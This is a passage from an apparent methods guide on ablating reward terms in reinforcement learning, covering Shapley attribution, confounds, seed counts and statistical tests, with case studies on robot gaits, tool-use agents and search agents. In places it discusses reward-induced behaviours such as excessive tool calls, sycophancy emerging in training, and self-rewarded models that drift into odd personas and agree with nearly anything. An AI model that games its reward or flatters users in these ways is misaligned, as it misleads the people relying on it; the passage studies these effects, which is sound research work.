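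When a full factorial would take too much compute, the experimenter can run leave-one-out and add arms that remove the terms known to reward the behaviour, in pairs or all at once. In the summary example, one extra arm without A and B would reveal the redundancy. With five terms, adding an arm for every pair brings the total to 16, half as many as the full factorial.

Removing a reward term can also have no effect for reasons other than redundancy, such as when the starting model already shows the behaviour. *STVG-R1* (2026), on locating objects in videos, reports almost identical training curves with and without a reward for correct formatting. The starting model already produced the required format, so the reward could change little. Measuring how often the starting model shows the behaviour would reveal this before any training.

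### What a Shapley value means

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives each term a share of the total change. Imagine adding the terms one at a time and recording how much each raises the behaviour rate when it joins. The Shapley value of a term is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

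where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of terms in S. In the summary example, A contributes 0.85 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, which averages to 0.45. B contributes 0.80 or 0, which averages to 0.40. The shares add up to 0.85, the full difference between having both terms and having neither.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley formula satisfies together. The shares add up to the total; two terms that always contribute equally get equal shares; a term that never changes anything gets zero; and if the experimenter adds two outcome measures together, the shares add too. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) calls its version of these properties "fairness axioms".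 They determine how to divide credit, but they don't predict what a developer would see after changing the reward.

The values 0.45 and 0.40 have a causal basis if the arms differ only in their reward terms and include enough seeds, because each is a weighted average of real retraining effects. But 0.45 is not the effect of removing A from the current reward, which is 0.05, or of adding A to the base reward, which is 0.85. It also doesn't mean that A caused half of the summaries, since no particular summary can be attributed to A or to B.

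A Shapley split can also hide what matters most for a repair, which is how many terms the developer has to remove to stop the behaviour. The two cases in the table have almost the same Shapley values, but the developer has to remove both terms if either is enough to produce the behaviour, and only one if both are needed. The interaction distinguishes the cases, so a report of Shapley values should include the interactions or, better still, the behaviour rate of every arm.

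The split also depends on how the experimenter divides the reward into terms. Suppose the behaviour rate is 1 if any suspected term is present and 0 otherwise. With two terms, each term's share is one half. If the experimenter rewrites the first term as two terms, each sufficient alone, each of the three terms gets one third. The original second term's share has fallen, although the full reward and the trained policy are the same.

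*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) applies a complete Shapley analysis to parts of an agent's output rather than to reward terms. It divides a search agent's output into reasoning, the decision to search or answer, the search query and the final answer. Either the trained model or its untrained predecessor writes each part, so all 16 combinations can run without retraining. Because no reward term changes, the analysis locates the improvement within the agent's output but does not identify the reward that produced it.

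Their results show that a share can be negative and that it depends on the measure. For one small Llama model on a set of factual questions, reasoning accounted for −23% of the improvement and the final answer for 66%. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the final answer received 38% of the credit under exact matching but −5% under more lenient scoring, because training had mostly taught that model to format its answers. Chandradevan and colleagues report percentages only if the total gain is at least four points, since dividing by a smaller total makes the shares unstable. Shares of a change in behaviour rate are unstable for the same reason when the rate barely changes between the full reward and none.

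### Confounds and remedies

Removing a term has side effects, such as changing the scale of the reward. If four terms each have a weight of 0.25, a perfect response scores 1 under the full reward and 0.75 after one term is removed, which makes an unchanged KL penalty effectively stronger. The experimenter can rescale the remaining terms so the total reward varies as much as before, and should report how far each arm moved from the reference policy. Normalizing advantages, as GRPO does, removes part of this problem.

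Removing a reward term can also change episode length. Suppose a robot gets a reward for reaching a door and a collision penalty that averages −0.2 per step. The penalty discourages long episodes as well as collisions, because each extra step lowers the total reward on average. Without it, the robot has less incentive to finish quickly, and longer episodes give any behaviour more chances to appear.

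Replacing the term with a constant separates these effects. In the robot example, a third arm subtracts 0.2 at every step whether or not the robot collides. Suppose the robot cuts corners in 70% of episodes under the full reward, in 40% with the constant and in 10% with no penalty. The time pressure then accounts for 30 percentage points and the information about collisions for another 30. Evaluating all arms for the same number of steps, or counting the behaviour per opportunity, prevents long episodes from inflating the rate.

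Under GRPO with a single score per response, a constant cancels out, so shuffling the term works better than replacing it with a constant. The software computes the term, then randomly reassigns its values among the responses to the same prompt. If one of four responses earned a brevity bonus of 0.1, one of the four still gets the bonus, but it may be the longest. Shuffling preserves the term's average and spread but removes its connection to brevity.

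Shuffling is still an imperfect control because it adds noise, which can slow learning, and breaks any correlation with the other terms, which changes the spread of the total reward. The shuffled run is therefore best compared with one that simply removes the term. If the behaviour disappears in both, the information in the term was probably responsible. If it survives shuffling but not removal, the term may have acted by creating differences within groups that would otherwise have produced no update. Replacing the entire reward with random numbers is a separate test of the optimizer.

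*RLAR* (2026) describes a system that builds a collection of reward tools, such as code checkers and language-model judges, and chooses a suitable one for each query. In a related control, the tools were chosen at random, and performance fell on almost every benchmark. Both arms used the same tools, so the drop suggests that matching tools to queries matters. However, a mismatched tool may still reward some systematic habit rather than just add noise, as when a judge of chat quality scores a mathematics answer.

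Removing a reward term can also eliminate a behaviour by changing what the robot explores. A bonus for approaching a door may lead a robot into a room where it can learn to push furniture. Without the bonus, the robot does not enter the room or learn to push furniture, even though the bonus never rewarded pushing. To address this, researchers can start some training episodes inside the room in every experimental condition, or replace the bonus with a potential-based term built from the same quantity, as Jeon and colleagues did for their humanoid robot.

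Developers usually tune the learning rate, the discount factor and other training settings for the full reward. An ablated arm that keeps these settings may do badly only because they don't suit the reduced reward. To avoid this, the experimenter should retune every arm with the same number of trials, choose the settings by task success rather than by the behaviour rate, and then rerun the chosen settings with fresh seeds. Comparing retuned arms estimates what would have happened if the developer had designed the system without the term. To estimate the effect of deleting the term from the existing training setup, the experimenter should keep the settings fixed, because the mismatch is part of that effect.

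An ablation arm that fails to learn the task can mislead. If a robot retrained without one reward term cannot stand, the absence of a limp does not show that the term caused the limp. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes preliminary runs in which disabling any single component often led to early collapse, which made the effects of the reward hard to interpret. The researchers therefore kept the rest of the training pipeline fixed and varied only the reward signals.

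A retrained model may learn some tasks and fail to learn others. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained models to operate Android phones. With a reward only for the final outcome, their 7-billion-parameter model's overall success rate rose from 32.8% to 39.7%. On hard tasks, however, they report that it scored 9.5%, below the untrained model's 14.3%. These percentages match two and three successes out of 21 tasks, so the difference may be a single task. Still, the model shows no sign of having learned the hard tasks, so a behaviour specific to them would have had little chance to appear.

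The experimenter should set a minimum level of task success before training and treat any arm below it as uninformative about the behaviour. It also helps to compare checkpoints that solve the same number of tasks, as Feng and colleagues did. If an arm keeps failing, the experimenter can start all arms from a model that already has some skill, or fix the cause of the failure in every arm. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) takes the second approach. An arm trained only on outcomes had drifted more often than the arm it was compared with, so the researchers repeated both with a stricter verifier as the reward. None of the new runs drifted. The accuracy of the outcome-only arm rose from 0.420 to 0.497, with much of the gain in two seeds that had drifted before.

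### Gaits from an energy penalty

In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a reward for moving at a target speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty on energy use. No term described a gait, but the robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, much as horses and sheep change gait with speed.

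When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty, the policies tapped their feet at high frequency, and one of the simulated robots fell after four seconds. This leave-one-out result shows a large, visible effect, but they don't report how many seeds they used for it. It is good evidence that the penalty was needed to prevent the tapping in this setup.

It is less clear whether the penalty had to be on energy. During training, the robot's energy use fell along with its torque, joint speed, foot slip and abrupt changes in action, all of which other researchers had penalized directly. A penalty on one of these might have produced the same gaits. An add-one-in arm could test this by replacing the energy term with such a penalty.

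The energy penalty was not sufficient to produce the gaits, which also depended on the terrain and the training procedure. When Fu and colleagues kept the penalty but trained on flat ground instead of slightly uneven terrain, all 10 training trials ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. They also trained one policy for the whole range of speeds. It learned to walk and trot but not to bounce, even though trotting wastes energy at high speed. They attributed this to the difficulty of the optimization, and solved it by first training the policy to imitate three specialists.

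*DeepTransition* (2023) argues that the main reason for changing gait is viability, meaning the avoidance of falls, rather than energy efficiency. On flat ground, switching from a walk to a trot improved both, so the two explanations made the same prediction. On ground with gaps, switching gait improved viability but not energy efficiency. *AllGaits* (2024) still lists energy, peak forces on the body, regularity of movement and viability as competing hypotheses. The 2021 ablation showed what one penalty did in one robot, which is a narrower question than why animals change gait.

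### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that the apparent quality of a reward can depend strongly on the training settings. They used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its performance is measured by the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

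Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, training 10 agents for each reward and setting. They ranked the rewards by task performance and compared the rankings across settings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, τ was between 0.04 and 0.12. They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts, and τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

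With only 10 agents per setting, chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement between rankings, but it does not explain the extreme cases, which the researchers reran. In 1,000 new trials per setting, one reward function averaged about 5,000 to 20,000 steps without hunger, summed over training, when the discount factor γ was 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 when γ was 0.8. In 30 further trials per algorithm, another reward function worked with one deep-learning algorithm and failed with another. Because the measure adds up performance throughout training, it favours rewards that speed up learning and is a weaker measure of the final policies.

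People overfit rewards to algorithms in the same way. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. In 15 of the 22 cases that allowed a comparison, the expert had tried and discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one under at least one standard algorithm.

Overfitting can spoil ablations. If developers tuned the reward while an algorithmic component was present, removing the component may lower performance only because the reward no longer fits. Similarly, if they tuned the algorithm around a reward term, removing the term may make training worse regardless of what the term contributed. Retuning each arm of the experiment addresses this, and repeating the ablation with a second algorithm or discount factor shows whether the result holds more widely.

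Researchers have since tried to make reward design less dependent on trial and error. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour, so that evaluating a reward no longer depends on one algorithm's results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which language models write and revise rewards. It tests 30 design choices on several methods and nine tasks with matched training budgets. Only four clearly helped, including a simple rule for keeping the best checkpoint. Many choices that seemed sensible, or had worked in their original setting, had small or uncertain effects elsewhere.

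### A five-term reward for tool use

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, report a nearly textbook leave-one-out study. They used GRPO to train language models to complete tasks with software tools, such as calendars and banking systems. The reward had five terms:

- validity, for tool calls that are well formed and run without errors (weight 0.5)
- coverage, for completing the required steps in order (0.5)
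- efficiency, a penalty for too many calls (0.15)
- tool names, for choosing the right tools (0.2)
- argument values, for filling in the right details (0.1)

They retrained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 350 steps with each weight set to zero in turn. Another arm kept all five terms but made the efficiency penalty stricter. For a task that needs four calls, the penalty began after four calls instead of the usual six. The scores below come from three benchmarks of tool use.

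| Arm | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| No coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| No efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| No tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| No argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Stricter efficiency | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Abdelaziz and colleagues conclude that every term matters on at least one benchmark, and that the tool-name term and the allowance for extra calls matter most. But they report one score per arm and don't say how many seeds they used. In a separate experiment, they changed the language model that generated the training data, and the BFCL score of Qwen3-4B fell by 6.4 points. They describe the results of that experiment as within noise, and by that standard so is the 6.0-point loss from removing the tool-name term.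 In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the measured effect of one reward term was 1.8 points with one seed and 0.2 with another.

The five removals lowered the BFCL score by 5.2, 2.4, 4.0, 6.0 and −1.6 points, a total of 16.0, but training with the full reward raised it by only 10.2. If the terms worked independently, the two totals should be roughly equal. Perhaps the terms depend on one another. But all five comparisons use the same full-reward run, so if that run scored high by chance, every loss looks too large. If its score was about 1.5 points too high, that would explain the whole discrepancy.

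The training settings may also have affected the results. Abdelaziz and colleagues picked each model's learning rate from three candidates and used the same settings for all the ablated arms. They note that two of their other models got sharply worse at the rate that suited Qwen3-4B, so the choice can matter a great deal. Trying all three rates in all seven arms would have taken 21 runs.

The ablation's larger limitation for tracing a behaviour is that it measures only benchmark scores. The efficiency term is meant to prevent excessive tool calls, which the coverage term encourages because each extra call is another chance to match a required step, but the table does not include the number of calls. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that the model without the argument-value term scored higher on BFCL because it made calls more aggressively, but confirming this would require a count of calls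 in each arm.

The reward formulas also suggest a redundancy that leave-one-out ablation would miss. The tool-name term rewards the share of calls that use a required tool, so an unnecessary call to any other tool lowers it. Removing only the efficiency penalty therefore leaves another deterrent to such calls. Retraining with both terms removed would show how much they limit unnecessary calls together.

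### Unfinished ablations of a search agent

Verma's *What Broke & Why* is unusually open about ablations that did not finish. The search agent's reward scored the answer by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. A second term rewarded grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supports the answer. Three penalties covered the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. The final version was

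F1 + g · (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

with a weight on each term in the brackets. The gate g is F1 · sigmoid(F1), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

| Change | Progress | Verma's finding |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | stopped near step 600 | collapse and excessive tool calls |
| No gate | finished | survived, but did worse |
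| Fixed gate | finished | worst of the structural changes |
| No Clip-Cov | finished | survived, but was unstable |
| No grounding | ran out of memory near step 618 | grounding appears essential |
| No cost penalty | paused near step 250 | none yet |
| No redundancy penalty | not started | none |

The first four rows change the structure of the training setup, and the last three each remove one term. Clip-Cov, a method for controlling entropy, is part of the optimizer, not the reward. Verma reports no repeat runs for any of these arms.

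The F1-only arm removed four terms at once, so it cannot show which of them had prevented the excessive tool calls. Verma credits the cost penalty, which is plausible because that term directly penalizes calls, but the penalty for repeated searches also discourages them. The arm that would isolate the cost penalty stopped at step 250, and the book rates that part of its evidence as pending. The book also proposes that several different rewards protect against collapse because they are unlikely to all stop providing a learning signal at the same time. The F1-only run is consistent with that idea, but adding back shuffled versions of the four terms would test it better, because they would still vary between responses but carry no information about good conduct.

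Stopping a run early also complicates the comparison. The main agent reached its best validation results at step 750, well after the F1-only arm had ended. Stopping a collapsed run saves money, and such runs often don't recover, but the experimenter should fix the stopping rule in advance and apply it to every arm. Removing the reward term may also have caused the memory failure in the grounding arm, since a policy that writes or searches more uses more memory. Discarding crashed runs would then hide part of the term's effect.

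Other evidence suggests that training on F1 alone does not always lead to collapse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* trains search agents on F1 alone with three seeds. One run collapsed badly between steps 130 and 190, but another was still improving at step 310, where it reached its highest accuracy, 0.352.

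## Repeating each run with different seeds

Two search agents trained with an F1 reward differed only in their seeds, but one collapsed while the other kept improving. If an experimenter had trained only one of them, their conclusion about the reward would have depended on the seed. An ablation therefore needs several runs in each arm.

### The run as the unit of replication

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a laboratory rat, and a learning algorithm with fixed settings to the rat's subspecies. A researcher who sends one rat through a maze a thousand times learns a lot about that rat, but not whether others of its subspecies would behave the same way. Likewise, a thousand test episodes from one policy don't show how much the behaviour rate varies between policies trained on the same reward.

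Such policies differ partly because their networks often start from random weights and partly because each agent generates its own training data. A lucky early success changes what the agent tries next, and therefore the data it learns from. Language models usually start from the same weights, so most of the variation comes from which responses they sample and the order of the prompts. Fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable, because other parts of the software and hardware can behave unpredictably. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies these sources of variation one at a time. In the Countdown experiments by Feng and colleagues, rounding alone made runs with the same seed diverge.

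If an arm has n runs and the experimenter tests each on m episodes, the variance of the arm's average behaviour rate is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation between runs, and σ_w² is the variance between episodes of one run, which is at most 0.25 for a behaviour that is either present or absent. More episodes per run reduce only the contribution from σ_w². The table uses σ_b = 0.189, the spread in Feng and colleagues' unpenalized runs, and σ_w² = 0.25.

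| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.086 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.045 |

Running ten times as many episodes from one policy barely changes the error, but spreading the original thousand episodes over five policies cuts it by more than half.

Counting episodes as independent repeats can make a chance difference between runs look certain. With this spread, two runs from the same arm differ by about 0.21 on average. If each contributes 1,000 episodes, a test that ignores which run each episode came from puts that difference at more than nine standard errors. The two policies do differ, but they were trained on the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain the difference. Episodes are the right unit only when the question is about one particular policy, such as whether to release it.

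Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the variation within a run by testing nine finished models and changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers. Across 20 seeds, accuracy varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, with the most variation on two mathematics benchmarks that have only 30 and 40 questions. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks. Running the same model on different computer clusters also shifted its accuracy by up to 8 points, so an ablation should evaluate every arm on the same hardware.

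Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most showed no significant improvement over the original. The clearest exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 28.7% for the original. Because the error bars cover only evaluation seeds, they support the claim that the released DeepScaleR model is better but don't show how often its training recipe would produce a better model.

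### Differences between identical arms

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They used the same algorithm (TRPO) and settings for every run and changed only the seed. When they divided the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test between the groups, averaged over all of training, gave p = 0.0016. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported such splits for TRPO and another algorithm, DDPG.

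These demonstrations show that identical arms can look different, but not how often this happens. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will produce strikingly different groups by chance.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often a test finds a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups from a set of 42 runs and tested each pair. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of cases. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, found one in slightly more than 5% of cases, and a test based on bootstrap intervals found one in about 10%. In the paper's opening example, two sets of five DDPG runs, first presented as "two famous Deep RL algorithms", differ with p = 0.031.

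A proper test on five runs per arm therefore gives slightly more false alarms than it should. Choosing which runs to report is worse. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.22 in the Countdown example. Henderson and colleagues note that papers often report only the top few runs, and some published code searches for the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who select seeds may be making multiple comparisons without realizing it. The experimenter can avoid this by listing the seeds before training and reporting every run.

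### How many runs an arm needs

The simplest analysis is to classify each run as showing the behaviour or not, using a threshold on the behaviour rate fixed in advance. Suppose 4 of 5 full-reward runs show the behaviour and 1 of 5 ablated runs does. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the reward made no difference. Five of the ten runs show the behaviour, and there are 252 ways to choose which five. In 25 of these, exactly four are full-reward runs, and in one, all five are. The probability in this direction is therefore 26/252, or 0.103, and including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to about 0.21.

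If the behaviour appears in 8 of 10 runs in one arm and 2 of 10 in the other, the difference is 60 percentage points and p is about 0.023. Even ten runs per arm may be too few. If the true rates are 80% and 20%, the chance of getting p below 0.05 is 64% with ten runs per arm and 38% with five. With three runs per arm, the most extreme result possible, 3 of 3 against 0 of 3, gives p = 0.10.

A behaviour that appears in none of an arm's runs could still appear under other seeds. If a share q of all possible runs would show it, the chance that n runs all lack it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 45% for 5 runs and 26% for 10, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 runs.

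Comparing the behaviour rates themselves usually needs fewer runs, because it uses the size of each rate. The number of runs needed depends on the effect size, which is the difference between the arms' means divided by the standard deviation between runs. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated how often several tests detect a true difference. The table gives their results for Welch's t-test at the 5% level with normally distributed outcomes.

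| Runs per arm | Effect of 0.5 | Effect of 1 | Effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | near 100% |

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ, each arm needs roughly 15.7 × (σ_b/δ)² runs, plus one or two when that number is small. With σ_b = 0.189, a difference of 0.2 in the behaviour rate requires about 14 runs per arm. For language-model training with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, Verma gives 16 seeds per arm to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

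The calculation requires an estimate of σ_b, which small pilot studies tend to underestimate. In an example by Colas and colleagues, an experiment needs 17 runs per arm to detect an effect of 0.9. If the pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, which can easily happen with five runs, the same calculation gives only 7. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs. A developer who has already trained the full-reward arm several times can use those runs in the pilot.

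The pilot has to measure the behaviour under study, because other measures can vary between seeds by very different amounts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. Benchmark results varied more between these seeds than between any of the training recipes. Yet the model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and its reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. Three seeds may be enough to detect a change in a behaviour this stable, even when they are too few to rank the recipes by accuracy.

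### Outcomes with two peaks

Runs of one arm sometimes fall into two groups, with a mean that describes neither. Patterson and colleagues used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, to train 1,000 agents to drive a car out of a valley. Most agents ended with a return near −450 and some near −250, giving a mean of about −425.

Comparing means can then hide the effect of a reward term. Suppose that in 6 of 10 full-reward runs the agent cuts corners in 95% of episodes, and in the other 4 it does so in 5%. The mean is 0.59. If every ablated run also has a rate of 0.59, the difference in means is zero, even though runs end at one of two extremes only when the term is present. Plotting one point per run shows this difference. If the runs form two clear groups, the experimenter can compare the share of runs in each group using Fisher's test. If the rates have a single peak, sorting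 runs into two groups wastes information. For normally distributed rates, even a threshold in the middle means that the experiment needs about 57% more runs than a comparison of means would.

When one of the groups is small, a few seeds can easily miss it. In another task, about 5% of Patterson and colleagues' DQN runs failed badly. Ten runs would include no such failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and in those cases the experimenter would overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. Some researchers report the interquartile mean, which is more stable because it drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs. But if a reward term causes a rare behaviour, the dropped runs may be the only ones that show it.

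A distribution with two peaks also affects the choice of test. Colas and colleagues found that the Mann–Whitney test, which many textbooks recommend for non-normal data, gave too many false positives when the two arms had differently shaped distributions. Removing a reward term can create such a difference. Welch's t-test was more robust, and they suggest a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, when in doubt.

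Reporting how widely individual runs vary also helps. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of individual runs, such as 90%. Unlike a confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty about the mean, it does not shrink towards zero width as runs accumulate. With at least 46 runs, the range from the lowest to the highest rate covers at least 90% of future runs with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution.

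### Sixty personas from one model

An experiment from October 2026 shows how far runs can diverge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts that were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the training program prompted the model to name a reward from 0 to 9, without giving criteria, and used that number as the reward. Zhong repeated this with 60 seeds. Half the runs used a follow-up question that told the model it could shape itself, and the other half used a plain request for a grade. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

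Every run ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, and others professed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party. One wrote incoherent strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always called itself Qwen3.5, but the trained versions gave names ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project and cautions that many of the trained models said yes to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed to be conscious.

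The sixty runs show that neither the prompts nor the wording of the follow-up determined the persona. A researcher with only one of these runs could easily have explained its persona by either.

Seeds probably matter less under an ordinary reward than this design suggests. When a fixed program scores the answers, every run faces the same scoring rule, even if it drifts towards an odd style. In Zhong's experiment, the model in training also gave the scores. If it happened to rate a few cheerful answers highly, the update made it more cheerful and may also have made it rate cheerfulness more highly. Small early differences between runs could therefore feed back into the reward. A difference that grew by 1% per step would be about 390 times as large after 600 steps, the length of these runs. Retraining with the original model as a fixed judge would show how much of the divergence comes from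 this feedback.

The starting model matters too. In *What am I, if not an AI?*, the training discouraged two models from identifying as language models, without specifying what to be instead. Mistral 7B became a Catholic American woman in most runs. Llama 3.1 8B produced a broader range of personas, most of them rural and working-class. The spread measured in one model therefore may not apply to another.

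### Matched seeds

An experimenter can train both arms with the same list of seeds and compare them pair by pair. If the paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between the arms' means is

2σ_b²(1 − ρ)/n

At ρ = 0.5, pairing reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of runs. At ρ = 0, pairing slightly hurts, because a paired t-test on five pairs has 4 degrees of freedom instead of 8 and so needs a larger difference to reach significance. With five pairs, pairing narrows the confidence interval only if ρ is above about 0.31.

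The correlation between paired runs usually fades during training. The runs begin with the same weights and prompts, but the first update that depends on the removed term makes their policies slightly different. The same random numbers can then produce different actions and experiences. The Countdown runs diverged after changes in rounding alone, and Zhong's runs diverged despite identical prompts. Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired, which is a sensible default for fully trained policies. Pairing helps more early in training, for example when finding the step at which sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) starts to differ between two arms.

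The experimenter can estimate ρ at each checkpoint by correlating the behaviour rates of paired runs, but should choose between a paired and an unpaired test before seeing the results. Using the same evaluation prompts in every arm is a separate kind of matching. It stays useful throughout training because a prompt that tends to elicit the behaviour in one arm tends to do so in the others.

### Bootstrap intervals and repeated tests

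A bootstrap interval estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For an ablation, the program draws n runs with replacement from the n runs in each arm, computes the difference between the arms' means, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. The program must resample whole runs, because resampling episodes from one policy leaves out the variation between runs.

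Resampling assumes that the observed runs represent the full distribution, but a few runs may not. If all five runs in an arm have a rate of zero, every resample gives zero and the interval for that arm has no width, although the true share of runs with the behaviour could be 45%.

Recommendations for the minimum number of runs vary widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) finds that bootstrap intervals for scores combining many tasks work well from about 10 runs per task, when each task's runs are resampled separately. It warns that the bootstrap is less useful for the mean of a single task with few runs. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap test below 50 runs, and *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, sets the minimum at 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Most ablations measure one behaviour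 in one environment with far fewer runs, so Fisher's test or Welch's t-test is safer than the bootstrap.

Testing many terms or behaviours raises the chance of a false positive. With five reward terms and four behaviours, there are 20 tests. If no term has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Five runs per arm are too few to reach this level with Fisher's test, because even 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 gives p = 0.008. Six runs per arm are enough only if all six full-reward runs show the behaviour and none of the ablated runs does.

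Naming one main behaviour before training is better because the correction for multiple comparisons then covers only the five terms. The other behaviours can still suggest hypotheses for later experiments. An experimenter who finds a promising term can retrain that term's arm and the full-reward arm with new seeds, then test only the new runs, since including the old ones would favour whichever term had looked important by luck. Adding seeds until p drops below 0.05 also raises the false positive rate, so the number of runs needs to be fixed in advance or determined by a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

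### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose there is enough compute for 30 runs and the reward has five suspected terms. Running 30 of the 32 possible combinations of terms once each would cover nearly all of them, but without repeats the experimenter could estimate the spread between runs only by assuming that most interactions are negligible. A leave-one-out study has six arms, one with the full reward and one with each term removed. With five runs per arm, it has a good chance of finding effects of two standard deviations but will miss most smaller ones. Testing only two of the five terms leaves three arms with ten runs each, which raises the chance of finding an effect of one standard deviation from 27% to 55%.

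The experimenter can often rule out terms without training anything, for example because a term is potential-based or has the same value for every response to a given prompt. A factorial design can also save runs.

In a leave-one-out study, the full-reward arm should get more runs than the others because every comparison uses it. With k removals, the most efficient split is about √k full-reward runs for each run of an ablated arm. For five removals and 30 runs, ten full-reward runs and four of each ablated arm give each comparison a standard error of σ_b√(1/10 + 1/4), or 0.59σ_b, compared with 0.63σ_b for an equal split. A larger full-reward arm also makes it less likely that a lucky baseline exaggerates every term's effect, as may have happened in the tool-use study by Abdelaziz and colleagues.

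For a large model, the budget may allow only one run per arm. If a model trained without a reward term clearly shows the behaviour, that one run is enough to disprove the claim that the term is necessary, although the term may still make the behaviour more common.

If the behaviour disappears in the ablated run, the evidence is weaker. Suppose the reward term raises the share of runs that show the behaviour from 20% to 80%. The chance that the full-reward run shows it and the ablated run does not is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. If the term has no effect and half of all runs show the behaviour anyway, the chance of the same result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The result therefore favours the causal explanation by a factor of about 2.6, which justifies another experiment but does not establish that the term caused the behaviour.

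A single ablated run is more informative when the developer can compare it with earlier runs that used the full reward. If the term has no effect, the ablated run is equally likely to fall anywhere when all the runs are ranked by behaviour rate, so the chance that it ranks below all 19 of 19 earlier runs is 1 in 20. This holds only if the earlier runs used the same model and recipe and the developer did not choose them for their results. If there are no such runs, the developer can repeat the ablation with many seeds on a smaller model and use the single large run to check whether the effect goes in the same direction.

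## Changing the strength of a reward term or a regularizer

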